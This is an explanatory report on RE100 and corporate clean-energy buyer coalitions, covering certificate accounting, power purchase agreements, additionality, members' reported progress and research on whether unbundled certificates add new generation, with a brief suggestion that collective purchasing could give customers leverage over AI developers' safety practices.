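# RE100 and corporate renewable-energy buyer coalitions as a model for collective AI purchasing

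## What are RE100 and the corporate clean-energy buyer coalitions?

RE100 is a coalition of companies that have publicly pledged to run their entire business on renewable electricity. Climate Group, an international non-profit, leads it in partnership with CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies through a yearly questionnaire. The two launched it at Climate Week NYC in 2014, according to RE100's *We are committed to 100% renewable power*. More than 400 companies now belong, including Apple, Google, Nestlé and Samsung Electronics. RE100 is an example of a buyer coalition, a group of purchasers who make a common commitment about what they will buy or on what terms, whether or not they buy together.

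Many members report that they already run on 100% renewable power. A company can truthfully say this whether its money led to a new wind farm that nobody would have built otherwise, or a register credits it with the output of a ten-year-old wind farm that would have kept running anyway. Both count because of how the grid works and how renewable power is assigned to buyers on paper.

### One megawatt-hour, from the turbine to the annual report

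Wind farms, gas plants and reactors all feed current into the same grid, where physics determines how it flows, regardless of who has contracted to buy it. Once a wind farm's output enters the grid, no instrument can distinguish it from the rest. *Making credible renewable electricity usage claims* (Braslawsky, Jones and Sotos, 2016), a paper for RE100's technical advisory group, therefore concludes that on a shared grid, only a contract can establish that a customer "uses" power from a particular source. A company with panels on its own roof or a private line to a plant avoids this problem, but most shops, offices and factories don't.

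Suppose a wind farm in Texas generates a megawatt-hour of electricity one night in March, roughly what an American household uses in five weeks. The plant's meter records the output, and the operator of an electronic registry issues one energy attribute certificate (EAC) into the wind farm's account. An EAC, called a REC in North America and a guarantee of origin in Europe, is a tradable record that one megawatt-hour was generated from a stated source. It lists a serial number, the plant's name, fuel and location, and the generation date. The wind farm sells the power into the Texas wholesale market that night at the going price, and it can sell the certificate later.

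Some months later, a broker buys the certificate and sells it to a chain of shops in Ohio. The broker cancels it in the registry so that it can't be sold again, and the chain enters one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity in its report for the year. Under the rules in RE100's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), a broker or supplier may cancel certificates on a customer's behalf, even in bulk for many customers at once, so the chain doesn't need its own registry account. The Texans who drew power that night can no longer call that megawatt-hour wind power, because the right to do so now belongs to the chain.

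RE100 treats the United States and Canada as a single market, so a company can use Texas certificates to claim renewable electricity in Ohio, even though the two states are on separate grids. RE100 concedes that criticism of using Texas certificates elsewhere in the country is understandable, but it accepts them. It would also accept a mainland certificate for a factory in Puerto Rico if the certificate system's own rules permit, though it strongly advises companies to buy locally. The electricity must be generated "reasonably close" to the reporting year. RE100 suggests the 21-month window used by Green-e, an American certification scheme, which runs from six months before the reporting year to three months after it. Under this approach, called annual matching, a company buys as many renewable megawatt-hours over the year as it consumes, so a certificate for solar power generated at noon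 can cover a freezer running at midnight.

The registry does guard against a second claim on the same megawatt-hour. But if a plant had accounts in two registries, each could issue a certificate for the same output, and two companies could each cancel one in good faith. Under RE100's guidance, one company should buy both certificates and make a single claim. Braslawsky and colleagues applied the same reasoning to customers who buy electricity directly from a wind farm. These customers cannot claim to be using wind power if they let the wind farm sell the certificates to someone else.

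Costa Rica is the clearest example of the gap between this accounting and the physical supply of electricity. Its grid is over 99% renewable, but RE100 still requires members operating there to buy renewable power actively. Costa Rica has a certificate registry, so a company that relied on the national mix would be claiming megawatt-hours that other companies had paid for. The rule is coherent as a way to assign ownership, but it has very little to do with whether anyone will build more renewable capacity.

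### What a company can sign

The Ohio chain bought an unbundled certificate, which is sold separately from the electricity whose generation it records. This type of purchase commits the buyer to the least, since the chain pays once, owes the wind farm nothing the next year, and keeps taking power from its usual utility. A supplier contract commits both sides to slightly more. The company's electricity retailer sells it a renewable product and cancels matching certificates from either a mix of plants or a named project.

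A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a contract, usually a long one, to buy a plant's output on agreed terms. In a physical PPA the buyer takes the power through the grid and, if it wants to claim renewable use, the certificates with it. A virtual PPA involves no delivery to the buyer at all. The two sides fix a price per megawatt-hour, call it K, and the plant sells its power on the open market for whatever price P it can get. For every megawatt-hour the buyer then pays the plant K − P, and when that figure is negative the payment runs the other way. The plant's revenue is

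P + (K − P) = K

whatever the market does. With K at $40, a market price of $25 means that the buyer pays $15; at a market price of $60 the plant pays the buyer $20. The buyer also gets the certificates, and continues to buy its actual electricity from its local utility.

If the Ohio chain had signed a virtual PPA with the same Texas wind farm, the current would still have flowed exactly as it did that March night. But a contract signed before construction would have given the wind farm's owner a buyer at a fixed price for many years, and therefore an income to borrow against, whereas an owner who hopes to sell certificates to brokers can show a bank only a forecast. That is a reason to investigate whether virtual PPAs get more plants built, but it doesn't show that they do.

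RE100 accepts both instruments. In *RE100について* (2026), a briefing for Japanese companies, Japan's environment ministry (環境省) lists eight ways of obtaining renewable power that count towards the pledge, including self-generation, PPAs, supplier contracts, unbundled certificates and what RE100 calls passive procurement. One form of passive procurement covers companies on grids that are at least 95% renewable and have no mechanism for assigning power to particular customers. RE100 currently recognises this form only in Paraguay, Uruguay and Ethiopia. The list classes virtual PPAs as direct purchases from a generator, separate from unbundled certificates, although the buyer doesn't receive the plant's power in either case. In RE100's (2025) disclosure report, unbundled certificates were the most used type of procurement, at 39% of the renewable electricity members reported.

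### Two ways to count emissions, and the missing third

Companies buy certificates largely because of how they account for carbon. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity, heat or steam that a company buys. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that RE100's rules follow, requires companies to report these emissions by two methods. The location-based method multiplies consumption by the local grid's average emissions rate. The market-based method uses the contracts and certificates the company holds.

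Suppose a company uses 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions figure is 40,000 tonnes. If it buys 100,000 unbundled certificates from existing wind farms that would have run anyway, its market-based figure drops to zero, but its location-based figure and the power stations' actual emissions don't change.

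This is less scandalous than it sounds, because both methods divide a grid's emissions among its customers, and Braslawsky and colleagues presented them that way. If one customer takes title to the wind power, the others are left with a dirtier remainder, and the total is unchanged. Braslawsky and colleagues also wanted such a system because customers who can choose their source can influence supply over time through their demand. That is a causal hypothesis, and the market-based figure falls to zero whether or not it is true.

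Neither method measures additionality, which is whether a purchase causes something that would not have happened without it. The additional generation is the renewable generation over some period minus what it would have been in otherwise identical circumstances without the purchase. The company's report contains neither figure, only the number of certificates cancelled. A company can cancel 100,000 certificates when its purchase added no generation, when it added as much as the certificates cover, or when it added more. The last could happen if one buyer's signature lets a developer finance a plant larger than that buyer needs. The dispute over corporate renewable purchases has gone on for so long because nobody observes what generation would have been without them. The only evidence that can settle it comes from comparisons with companies, plants or markets where the purchases did not occur.

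In an RE100 document, Braslawsky and colleagues stated that a company need not show additionality to claim that it uses renewable power. RE100's 2025 guidance describes procurement that adds capacity which would not otherwise exist as central to buying with impact, but does not require it. The same guidance does cite additionality as one reason for not counting nuclear power. It argues that voluntary purchases are unlikely to bring about new reactors, so members would approach their targets without any collective change on the grid. The same objection could apply to certificates from an existing wind farm whose owner barely notices the income, yet RE100 counts those, subject to limits on the plant's age.

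RE100 also does not insist on regulatory surplus, which means going beyond what the law already requires. If a large consumer must buy a government-set quota of renewable power, it may count those purchases towards its pledge as long as they meet the other criteria. Even an additional wind farm can fail to reduce emissions. Braslawsky and colleagues pointed out that where a law caps the power sector's total emissions, as in the European Union, a voluntary purchase effectively avoids no emissions unless the scheme has some mechanism for crediting the reduction, because others can use the room under the cap.

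### Who belongs to RE100, and on what terms

RE100 generally requires members to use at least 0.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, the same as the 100,000 megawatt-hours in the example above. Smaller companies can join if they are influential in their industry or country, and Japan's environment ministry notes that the minimum for Japanese companies is half as high. Companies that operate wholly in fossil fuels, aviation, munitions, gambling or tobacco, or that earn most of their revenue from selling power, cannot join. Members must refrain from lobbying for fossil fuels against renewable generation. Annual fees are $6,750, or $18,000 for a "gold" membership with extras such as speaking slots at events. These fees are trivial for a company of this size, so any substantial cost of the pledge comes from buying renewable electricity.

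Each company commits its whole corporate group and picks its own target year. Since March 2025, RE100 has expected new members to reach 100% renewable electricity by 2040, with interim targets of 70% by 2030 and 90% by 2035. It may accept a date as late as 2050 from companies headquartered in Asia, Africa or South America, because it concedes that 2040 is unrealistic in some markets there. Their interim targets are 60% by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Existing members need only meet the older, looser schedule, which set 2050 as the latest date for everyone.

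Some companies joined RE100 after their target year had already passed. RE100's member list shows the Dutch telecoms company KPN joining in 2014 with a target year of 2013, and the software company SAP joining in 2015 with a target year of 2014. RE100 accepts companies that already use 100% renewable electricity, provided they stay at that level. BMW, by contrast, joined in 2015 with a target year of 2050. Members that use more electricity tend to choose later dates. The average target year was 2031 in RE100's 2025 guidance, but 2035 in its disclosure report of the same year, which weights members by electricity use. A count of members therefore somewhat overstates how fast the coalition is moving, and it cannot show how joining affected any one member.

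Members report every year through CDP's questionnaire. CDP calculates a company's renewable share by dividing the renewable electricity it bought or generated for itself by all the electricity it consumed, according to RE100's reporting guidance (RE100, 2026). If the company's own consumption figures disagree, CDP uses the larger one. RE100 recognises claims of renewable use that meet its technical criteria. In the 2025 report, members claimed renewable electricity for 53% of their consumption, but RE100 recognised only 42%. Results appear with a delay, and the 2026 progress table will come out in 2027, according to RE100's accountability guidance (RE100, 2026).

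RE100 can ask a company that no longer meets its requirements to leave, and it refers doubtful cases to an advisory committee. It is more lenient when a company misses its target because renewable power isn't available to buy in a country. RE100's guidance describes this as a failure of the market and invites the company to complain about it publicly.

The ministry's yearly count of members rose from 14 in March 2015 to 223 in March 2020 and 444 in March 2025, then slipped to 443 at 31 March 2026. Over that last year, Japanese membership rose by four to 95, while membership from everywhere else fell by five. The coalition has stopped growing in numbers, at least for now, but it is still a very large block of demand. The 405 companies that contributed data to the 2025 report together consumed 545 terawatt-hours a year, about 2% of the electricity the world generates.

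RE100's members pledge individually, and the coalition does not pool their purchases, so the 545 terawatt-hours is not a shared purchasing budget. There is no common contract, and no one negotiates for the whole group. RE100 lobbies governments and supplies the rules CDP uses to measure the results, but it does not advise companies on how to buy.

### Pledge groups, trade associations and joint purchases

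People use "buyer coalition" for at least three different arrangements. RE100 is a pledge group whose members share a target and a rulebook but decide for themselves how to buy. Its influence over them comes from publicity, since each has announced a target date and CDP checks their numbers.

A trade association promotes its members' interests in a market without requiring them to promise anything about their own purchases. The leading American example is CEBA, which changed its name from the Clean Energy Buyers Association to the Corporate Energy Buyers Association in 2026. CEBA (2026) describes its members as energy customers of all sizes, suppliers and service providers, so it includes sellers of power as well as buyers. It reported that companies announced more than 27 gigawatts of clean-energy capacity in the United States in 2025, with nuclear overtaking wind as the second-largest technology.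 The figure counts deals signed by individual companies rather than by CEBA, and it includes technologies that do not count toward an RE100 pledge, so adding it to RE100's results would be misleading.

In a joint purchase, several companies negotiate together to buy a plant's output, and each takes a share. A developer that would not build for one small customer may well build for six, and the six can reject a deal together. Joint purchases are rarer and take more work, because the companies have to agree on price, contract length and risk before anyone signs. RE100 encourages, but does not require, members to combine their demand in countries where renewable power is hard to buy. RE100's *Our publications* lists a 2022 briefing on Taiwan in which members were pressing for aggregated PPAs of this type. A company can belong to all three.

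Such coalitions appeal to people concerned with AI safety because customers could have more leverage together than alone. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has many customers. If one of them insisted on a safety condition, a term of purchase about how the developer tests, secures, releases or reports on its models, the developer could refuse and lose very little. The customer would then have to give way or do without a tool that its competitors have. If several hundred customers set the same condition, the developer would lose more by refusing, no single buyer would fall behind its rivals by insisting, and the buyers would need to draft the condition and check compliance only once. RE100's *Unlocking corporate leadership on renewables* (2026) makes a similar case for RE100, referring to the use of its members' "collective power"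 to win policy changes. But the leverage over AI developers would come from customers withholding their money together, as they can in a joint purchase. RE100 is a pledge group and does not negotiate purchases for its members, so those who want to bargain together have to arrange it among themselves.

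## What have RE100 members bought, and has membership changed it?

RE100's yearly disclosure report is the best record of what its members buy as a group. The latest, the "2024" report, came out in May 2025. It uses data from 405 of the 424 companies RE100 asked, usually covering calendar year 2023. RE100 planned to publish the next company results in the first quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 its publications page listed nothing newer, and Japan's environment ministry (環境省) was still using the 2024 report.

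### Claimed and recognised use

Members claimed 289 of the 545 terawatt-hours (TWh) they consumed as renewable (53%), and RE100 recognised 231 TWh (42%). Both shares had risen by three percentage points in a year.

The gap is much wider among companies that say they have reached their goal. 78 companies reported exactly 100%, but RE100 recognised only 32 at that level. The 78 used a total of 96 TWh and the 32 used 4 TWh, so RE100 can confirm success mainly for companies that don't use much electricity. Some of the others narrowly missed 100%. RE100 recognised 111 companies at 90% or more, compared with 141 that claimed to be in that range.

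A claim can fail even when the company bought as many certificates as it said. A company might use 60,000 megawatt-hours a year in Germany and 40,000 in South Korea, and buy 80,000 German certificates and 20,000 Korean ones. Its purchases equal its total consumption, so it reports 100%. But RE100 ignores any purchases in a market beyond what the company used there, so it would recognise 60,000 megawatt-hours in Germany and 20,000 in South Korea, or 80% of consumption. If the company had told CDP where it bought its certificates but not where it used its electricity, RE100 would have recognised nothing, because it could not have checked the purchases against consumption in either country.

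RE100 also rejects claims that break its technical criteria or lack supporting detail. Some companies deliberately buy more certificates than they need, in case a plant under a PPA generates less than they expected.

Missing country data probably explains most of the 58 TWh gap. Eight companies, which together used 57 TWh, did not break down their consumption by country, so RE100 recognised none of their claims. Alphabet, Anheuser-Busch InBev, Microsoft and Starbucks account for nearly all of that consumption. The eight may not have claimed all of it as renewable, but Alphabet and Microsoft are both on the environment ministry's list of members at 100%.

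Alphabet and Microsoft may still have bought as much as they claimed. Stone (2026), in *Meta, Amazon, Google, and Microsoft accounted for half of corporate PPA deals*, reported that the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that those four companies accounted for 49% of the world's clean-power PPAs in 2025. Two of the largest buyers had a recognised share of zero because they did not complete part of a questionnaire. Recognition depends on whether a company has documented its claim under RE100's rules, so a company that paid for a new wind farm can go unrecognised while another is recognised for certificates from a wind farm that would have run anyway.

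Industry averages have the same problem. The recognised share for hospitality members fell from 72% to 19% in a single year, but RE100 puts only eight companies in that category. If Starbucks is one of them, its missing country data may explain much of the fall.

Readers are still more likely to come across the figure of 78 than 32. The ministry's briefing lists all 78 companies as having achieved 100%, printing a company's name in red if its disclosures support the claim and in black if the claim rests only on the company's own report. From its 2025 report onwards, RE100 publishes only the share it recognises for each member, with a breakdown of why other claims failed. This removes the more flattering number, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see how far members' own claims exceed the evidence.

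The recognised share may also fall in the next report, even if members' purchases don't change. The 2025 report is the first to apply an age limit to each company's progress. Power from plants more than 15 years old can count for no more than 15% of a company's consumption, though some contracts are exempt.

### The purchases themselves

RE100's last three reports divide members' renewable electricity by how they obtained it, in TWh:

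| Type of purchase | 2022 report | 2023 report | 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbundled certificates | 73 | 96 | 108 |
| Contracts with suppliers | 36 | 56 | 80 |
| PPAs | 64 | 73 | 75 |
| Own generation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Passive procurement | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 182 | 234 | 276 |

The last total is lower than the 289 TWh that members claimed, presumably because some companies claimed renewable use without explaining how they bought it.

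RE100 members' renewable electricity rose by 94 TWh over the three reports. Supplier contracts accounted for 44 TWh of the increase, unbundled certificates for 35 TWh, and power purchase agreements (PPAs) for only 11 TWh. PPAs fell from 35% of the total to 27%, while supplier contracts rose to 29% and unbundled certificates stayed at about 39%.

RE100 attributes the falling PPA share to its growth in Asia, where companies have fewer opportunities to sign PPAs. Of the 32 companies that joined between the last two reports, 24 have their headquarters in Asia, and those 24 account for 94% of the newcomers' electricity use. Existing members also bought 10 TWh more renewable electricity in Asia than the year before, mostly through suppliers.

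Members bought almost equal amounts of electricity through physical and virtual PPAs. Among those whose claims RE100 could both recognise and publish, Walmart bought the most, with 3.5 TWh, four-fifths of it through virtual PPAs. Nestlé bought 2 TWh, nearly all of it through physical PPAs. The ranking leaves out some very large PPA buyers because they didn't report enough detail.

These figures only cover power that plants have already delivered, and a company may sign a PPA years before the plant starts running. By early 2025, BloombergNEF had counted 57 gigawatts of renewable purchases signed by members, according to Climate Group's *RE100’s electricity consumption overtakes South Korea’s* (2025). If those plants ran at a quarter of their full capacity, a rough assumption for a mix of wind and solar, they would generate about 125 TWh a year. Members reported only 75 TWh from PPAs. Incomplete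 disclosure and different definitions could explain part of the difference, but some of it probably comes from plants that were not yet running. PPA volume may therefore rise in later reports even if members sign nothing new.

Members also seem to be buying from newer plants, but changes in reporting make it unclear how much their buying has changed. The share of their purchases from plants less than 15 years old rose from 53% to 63% in a year, reaching 169 TWh. RE100 thinks members were probably switching plants ahead of the age limit. However, the share of purchases for which members gave the plant's starting date also rose, from 52% to 73%. That could have produced much of the same increase, because a purchase from a young plant is counted in the under-15 share only once the member reports the plant's date. The average age of the plants rose from 11 years to 13, which is hard to explain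 by a simple move to newer plants, but could be explained by members reporting dates for more old ones.

The clearest pattern is that PPAs are associated with younger plants. Age also differs by region. The average plant that members buy from in North America started up in 2016, compared with 2006 in Europe.

### The same 305 companies over two years

Averages for the whole membership reflect both what existing members do and which companies join, so RE100 tracked the 305 companies that contributed to all three reports. Over two years, their electricity use rose by more than 12%. The share they claimed as renewable rose from 48% to 58%, while the share RE100 recognised rose from 41% to 44%.

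Because consumption grew, the percentages hide what happened to the rest of their electricity. Suppose the group started out using 100 units and ended up using 112:

| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed as renewable | 48 | 65 |
| Everything else, on members' own claims | 52 | 47 |
| Recognised as renewable | 41 | 49 |
| Everything else, on RE100's count | 59 | 63 |

The electricity that companies did not buy as renewable fell by about a tenth according to their own figures, but rose by about 6% according to RE100's. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how much of the electricity that RE100 doesn't recognise as renewable came from sound purchases with poor paperwork. The gap between the two measures doubled from 7 percentage points to 14, so the uncertainty is now larger than the recorded progress.

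The purchases behind the increase were mostly unbundled certificates and supplier contracts. RE100 found that long-standing members were not getting significantly more renewable electricity from PPAs than two years earlier. Its explanation about Asia accounts for the PPA share falling as other purchases grew, but not for why the amount of PPA power these members received hardly rose. Most of the 11 TWh rise across the whole membership probably came from other members.

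Members changed what they bought, mainly by buying more of the products that require the least commitment. This change doesn't show whether certificates or PPAs lead to new power plants.

This comparison has problems even as a description. At least 88 of the 305 companies merged, made an acquisition or sold part of their business during the period, and RE100 did not adjust for these changes. A manufacturer that sells a division heavily reliant on coal power will report a higher renewable share without buying any more renewable power. The 305 companies also exclude every member that left or stopped reporting, likely including some that found the pledge hardest to keep.

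### Would these companies have bought it anyway?

Suppose members get 53% of their electricity from renewable sources and otherwise similar companies outside RE100 get 35% (the second number is invented). The 18-point difference measures the effect of membership only if members would also have been at 35% without joining. If they would have reached 48% anyway, membership added 5 points, and the other 13 reflect the kind of company that joins. Readers can't correct for this selection effect using RE100's disclosure report, because it covers only members.

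RE100 probably attracts companies that are already doing well on renewable electricity. KPN and SAP had passed their own target years before they joined, and one of the newcomers in the 2024 report joined at 100%. RE100 offers members public recognition and a yearly check of their figures, which are both most useful to a company that already expects good results. A 2018 paper on RE100's publications list is subtitled "How RE100 companies have an edge on their peers". If members do have that edge, their peers make a poor control group for measuring the effect of membership.

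Companies outside RE100 have many of the same reasons to buy renewable energy. CDP scores companies on their environmental disclosures, and investors use the scores. According to the environment ministry's briefing, CDP gives extra points to companies that get at least half their energy from renewable sources, with more at 75% and 99%. It also rewards companies that get at least a quarter of their low-carbon energy through PPAs. Companies can earn these points without joining RE100.

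RE Action, a smaller Japanese pledge separate from RE100, shows selection in both who joins and who leaves. It is open to companies, local authorities, schools and hospitals that are mostly too small for RE100. In the year to March 2026, 31 organisations joined and 36 left, leaving 385, according to 再エネ100宣言 RE Action協議会's *再エネ100宣言 RE Action 2025年度事業報告書* (2026). Membership can earn an applicant extra points for certain subsidies or public contracts, which sometimes prompts an organisation to join. A growing number have left because of cost or a change in management policy. If the organisations that find renewable power expensive leave, the average renewable share among the rest will rise even if nobody buys more.

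Selection can also make RE100 look less effective than it is. It deliberately recruits in countries where renewable power is hard to buy, and it offers companies there help with lobbying. A manufacturer that joins because it can't find a supplier will start with a low share of renewable power and lower the members' average. Comparing members with non-members without allowing for this could hide a real effect.

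Comparing a company before and after it joined avoids some of these problems, but other conditions also change over time. Between the last two reports, members' renewable share rose from 30% to 58% in Vietnam, from 23% to 39% in India, and from 50% to 59% in China, which had already passed its 2030 target for renewable capacity by mid-2024. Companies that never signed a pledge presumably found renewable power easier to buy there too.

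The Japanese members' records suggest that membership alone explains little of the variation between companies. The builder Daiwa House got 0% of its electricity from renewable sources in the 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports, but 82% in the 2024 report. Fujifilm got 5% in the 2019 report and 4% in the 2024 report. Both had signed the same pledge, although Daiwa House's target year was 2040 and Fujifilm's was 2050.

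The timing of the gains is also hard to explain as an effect of joining. Daiwa House, Mitsubishi Estate and Sekisui House first appear in the reports in different years, yet all three gained more than 20 points between the 2021 and 2022 reports. This looks more like a change in what Japanese companies could buy, or what it cost, than a delayed response to signing. Three companies are too few to establish that, and a pledge might still determine which companies buy more when the market improves.

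A better test would match each joiner with a company outside RE100 in the same country and industry, with similar electricity use and a similar renewable share before the joiner signed. It would then compare how much the two companies' renewable shares changed afterwards. Much of the data may already exist, because more than 22,000 companies answered CDP's questionnaire in 2025 and its questions about renewable purchases are not only for RE100 members. The test should weight results by electricity use, because a few huge buyers matter more than the average member. In the American market, for example, CEBA found that contracted clean-energy capacity rose by 12% in 2025 while the number of companies signing deals fell by 40%.

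Even carefully matching members with similar non-members would miss companies' private plans. A board that decides to switch to renewable power may sign the pledge in spring and the contracts in autumn, making it appear that the pledge caused the contracts. RE100's minimum electricity use for joining offers a possible way around this, because companies just above the threshold should be much like those just below it. If joining leads companies to buy more renewable power, purchases should jump at the threshold. However, RE100 admits some influential smaller companies, so the threshold isn't strict, and there may be too few companies near it to detect a modest effect.

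Comparing members with non-members could also underestimate RE100's influence. If its lobbying makes renewable power easier for everyone to buy, non-members will buy more too, and the difference between the two groups will shrink.

### Missed targets and departures

Members can change their target years, and 15 said in the 2024 report that they had done so. Eight, six of them headquartered in Asia, had chosen an earlier year, and seven had chosen a later one.

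However, the average target year that RE100 reports for existing members, weighted by electricity use, moved from 2032 to 2034, mainly because large companies, which tend to have later targets, are using more electricity. The coalition's consumption can therefore take longer to become renewable even if every company keeps its commitment.

According to the environment ministry's briefing, there is no penalty for missing a target. RE100's accountability document is mostly about publicity. Each member's progress appears in a public table, and a company that wants RE100 to support a statement about its progress must use figures that RE100 has checked and should describe any barriers it faces. RE100 may refuse to verify the figures if the data are repeatedly missing or wrong. This gives RE100 some control over the statements it endorses, but the document sets out no sanction for a company that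 makes an announcement without RE100's support.

Seiko Epson aimed to use 100% renewable electricity by 2023 and stood at 84% in the 2024 report. The gap may only reflect timing, since a company that converts its last factory in December will still show a shortfall for the year. Co-op Sapporo, a Japanese retail co-operative, is harder to excuse because it reported 0% four times in a row and then nothing for the next three reports. The ministry still listed both as RE100 members in February 2026.

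Most of the barriers that members report are market conditions, for which RE100 makes allowances. In the 2024 report, 145 companies cited high cost or limited supply in at least one country, while only 13 cited internal reasons. Companies have an incentive to blame the market, but only 4% of the members operating in South Korea buy renewable power for all their consumption there, which suggests that these barriers are real.

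Meta is the most prominent member to have left RE100, and a missed target was not the reason. It joined in 2016, aiming to reach 100% renewable electricity by 2020, and says it has matched its annual electricity use with clean energy since then. On 24 July 2026 it confirmed that it had left. Climate Group said Meta could no longer meet the technical criteria because it had invested in new gas power, according to The Straits Times' *Meta quits clean energy pledge amid gas-powered data centre push*. Meta called the decision "mutual", as Engadget's *Meta has pulled out of a renewable energy initiative* noted, and has committed to 10 gas plants since 2025 to help power its AI data centres.

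Climate Group's explanation is a little puzzling, because RE100's technical criteria mainly determine which renewable purchases count. Under annual matching, a company can run on gas every night and still report 100% renewable electricity if it buys enough certificates. A membership rule in the ministry's briefing fits the case better, since it bars members from working to expand fossil-fuel assets. If that was the objection, RE100 parted with Meta over conduct that the reported renewable percentage does not measure.

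Meta says its goal of matching all its electricity use with clean energy hasn't changed. If it keeps buying as before, that would be some evidence that RE100 was not the reason for its purchases, at least in recent years. But Meta may be unusual, because it has its own reasons to sign long contracts and far more money than most members. Microsoft may be the next test of the rule. In June 2026 it agreed to take gas-fired electricity from Chevron for a data centre in Texas, and a month later The Straits Times still counted it as an RE100 member.

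## Do unbundled certificates lead to new renewable generation?

Unbundled certificates make up 39% of RE100 members' renewable electricity, so the coalition's effect on supply depends heavily on whether buying them leads to new plants. Most of the evidence suggests that buying certificates a year at a time leads to very little new generation, though researchers have had to infer this from models, interviews and prices.

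### From a certificate to a new plant

Buying a certificate doesn't make an existing wind farm generate more, because turbines cost so little to run that the owner already runs them whenever the wind blows. Voluntary buyers can therefore increase wind generation only if they lead someone to build new turbines or replace old ones (Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein, 2014, *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market*).

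Unbundled certificates lead to new renewable generation only if companies' purchases raise the price of certificates. Developers must also expect the higher price to last, or find a buyer who will guarantee it, and the extra income must make at least one more plant worth building. Otherwise the money goes to plants that already exist or that developers would have built anyway.

Higher demand for certificates often hardly moves the price, because there are more certificates than companies want. Suppose the plants in a market produce 100 million certificates a year and companies want 60 million. A certificate costs almost nothing to produce, so owners will accept a very low price rather than sell nothing. If demand rises to 80 million, 20 million are still left over and the price stays low. Buyers have to outbid each other only when the surplus is nearly gone. Much of the surplus comes from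 old plants, or from newer ones built to earn a subsidy or meet a government quota, and these keep producing certificates however little voluntary buyers pay.

Even a good price may count for little with a lender if nobody has promised to keep paying it. As an illustration, take a wind project that needs $40 for every megawatt-hour over a 25-year life and expects $37 from selling its power:

| Certificate sales | Value per MWh over the plant's life | Total income per MWh | Does the project go ahead? |
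|---|---|---|---|
| $1 each, 25-year contract | $1.00 | $38.00 | No |
| $5 each, 25-year contract | $5.00 | $42.00 | Yes |
| $5 each, three-year contract | $1.21 | $38.21 | No |
| $5 each, no contract | $0 if lenders ignore it | $37.00 | No |

The $1.21 is the value of three years of payments spread over 25 years at an interest rate of 8%. A buyer who signed for only three years would have to pay more than $12 per certificate to get this project built.

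A developer with a windier site might expect $41 from power sales alone. That project goes ahead with or without certificates, so the $5 contract would increase the owner's profit without adding generation. But a project that is only 50 cents short could go ahead with the $1 contract. The effect of certificates depends on how many projects fall just short of being profitable and how much of the certificate income their lenders will count.

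### American wind farms

Michael Gillenwater, who runs the non-profit Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, argued that cancelling a certificate may have no effect on emissions from power generation (Gillenwater 2008). He later interviewed investors and other professionals in the American wind industry about the ranges of costs and returns they expected. He then used those ranges to simulate an investor's decision many times, drawing different values each time. In *Probabilistic decision model of wind power investment* (Gillenwater 2013), he concluded that the voluntary certificate market was unlikely to have changed developers' decisions.

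Gillenwater and two co-authors then studied 248 American wind farms registered with Green-e, whose certified power made up 65% of the country's voluntary market in 2010. They estimated each farm's output from weather data and calculated the price per megawatt-hour that would give investors their minimum return over 25 years, allowing for a federal tax credit. They compared this price with the average wholesale price in the farm's state, then added income from voluntary certificates, at $6.70 in the western states and $2.10 elsewhere.

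Certificates made a small number of farms profitable that would otherwise have lost money, if investors could count on those prices for all 25 years. But developers could rarely get a contract for longer than three years, and investors said they usually valued certificates without a contract at zero. When Gillenwater and colleagues counted only three years of certificate income, the effect was too small to show on a chart.

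Their model also classed some farms as unprofitable even with certificate income, although developers had built them. The farms may have cost less than the model assumed, or they may have sold certificates to utilities, which many states require to buy a quota of renewable power. Nearly 96% of the capacity in the sample could sell into at least one state quota market with regular trading, and the average farm qualified in seven states. The capacity registered with Green-e was also three or four times what the whole voluntary market needed. Gillenwater and colleagues concluded that investors were building to sell to the utilities and using voluntary buyers as a "backstop" for leftover certificates.

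That explanation is plausible, but the unprofitable farms are also a reason to doubt the model. It used typical costs and statewide average prices, and if those are wrong by more than $2 for a particular farm, the model cannot show whether a $2 certificate mattered there. The finding that certificates have almost no effect relies mainly on what investors said about income without a contract. Those interviews took place when certificates were cheap, and Gillenwater and colleagues accepted that a much higher and more dependable price would change their conclusion. They also left out solar farms and most of the green tariffs that utilities sell.

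### Norwegian hydropower for German customers

The European market shows more clearly where a surplus can come from. Langer and Brander (2024), researchers in energy modelling and carbon accounting, examined the guarantees of origin that energy suppliers cancelled in Germany in 2017. Of these, 47% came from Norway, 90% from hydropower, and 83% from plants more than 20 years old. The sale of these certificates can't have caused plants that old to be built.

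The certificates also brought in little money. Almost all sold for less than €3 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average German wholesale power price of about €70 in 2024. Some buyers paid more for certificates from newer plants, but not enough to make up much of a new plant's income.

Langer and Brander argue that certificates are now less likely to matter even for new plants. In 2009, wind and solar power cost more than gas, by far more than €3. By their account, onshore wind became the cheapest source of electricity in 2011 and large solar farms in 2015, so a new plant can now compete without certificates, and the revenue from selling them is extra profit. This is true of the average plant, but some projects are still slightly short of being competitive, and the average doesn't show how many.

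The German figures are also old. The share of hydropower has since fallen as Europe has built more wind and solar, and the published statistics no longer give the plants' ages. RE100's 15-year age limit would now exclude most certificates from very old dams. But an age limit doesn't show which newer plants developers would have built anyway.

### Two versions of the same grid

Energy modellers can compare the same grid with and without companies buying certificates, which researchers cannot do with a real grid. They calculate the cheapest mix of plants that will meet demand in each case. Langer, Brander, Lloyd and colleagues (2024), in *Does the purchase of voluntary renewable energy certificates lead to emission reductions?*, reviewed eight such studies of corporate purchases and compared results from the five for which they obtained data.

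In models that included recent government policies, annual matching did not significantly reduce emissions. The models met companies' demand with the cheapest renewable plants available, which investors would have built even without corporate demand for certificates. For example, if a model builds 50 gigawatts of wind power without corporate buyers, and companies then ask for 20, it can assign them 20 of the same 50. Emissions did fall significantly when companies matched their consumption hour by hour with power from new plants nearby.

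All the models included only newly built plants. Real buyers can also use certificates from old dams and existing wind farms, so the actual market probably leads to less new generation than these results suggest.

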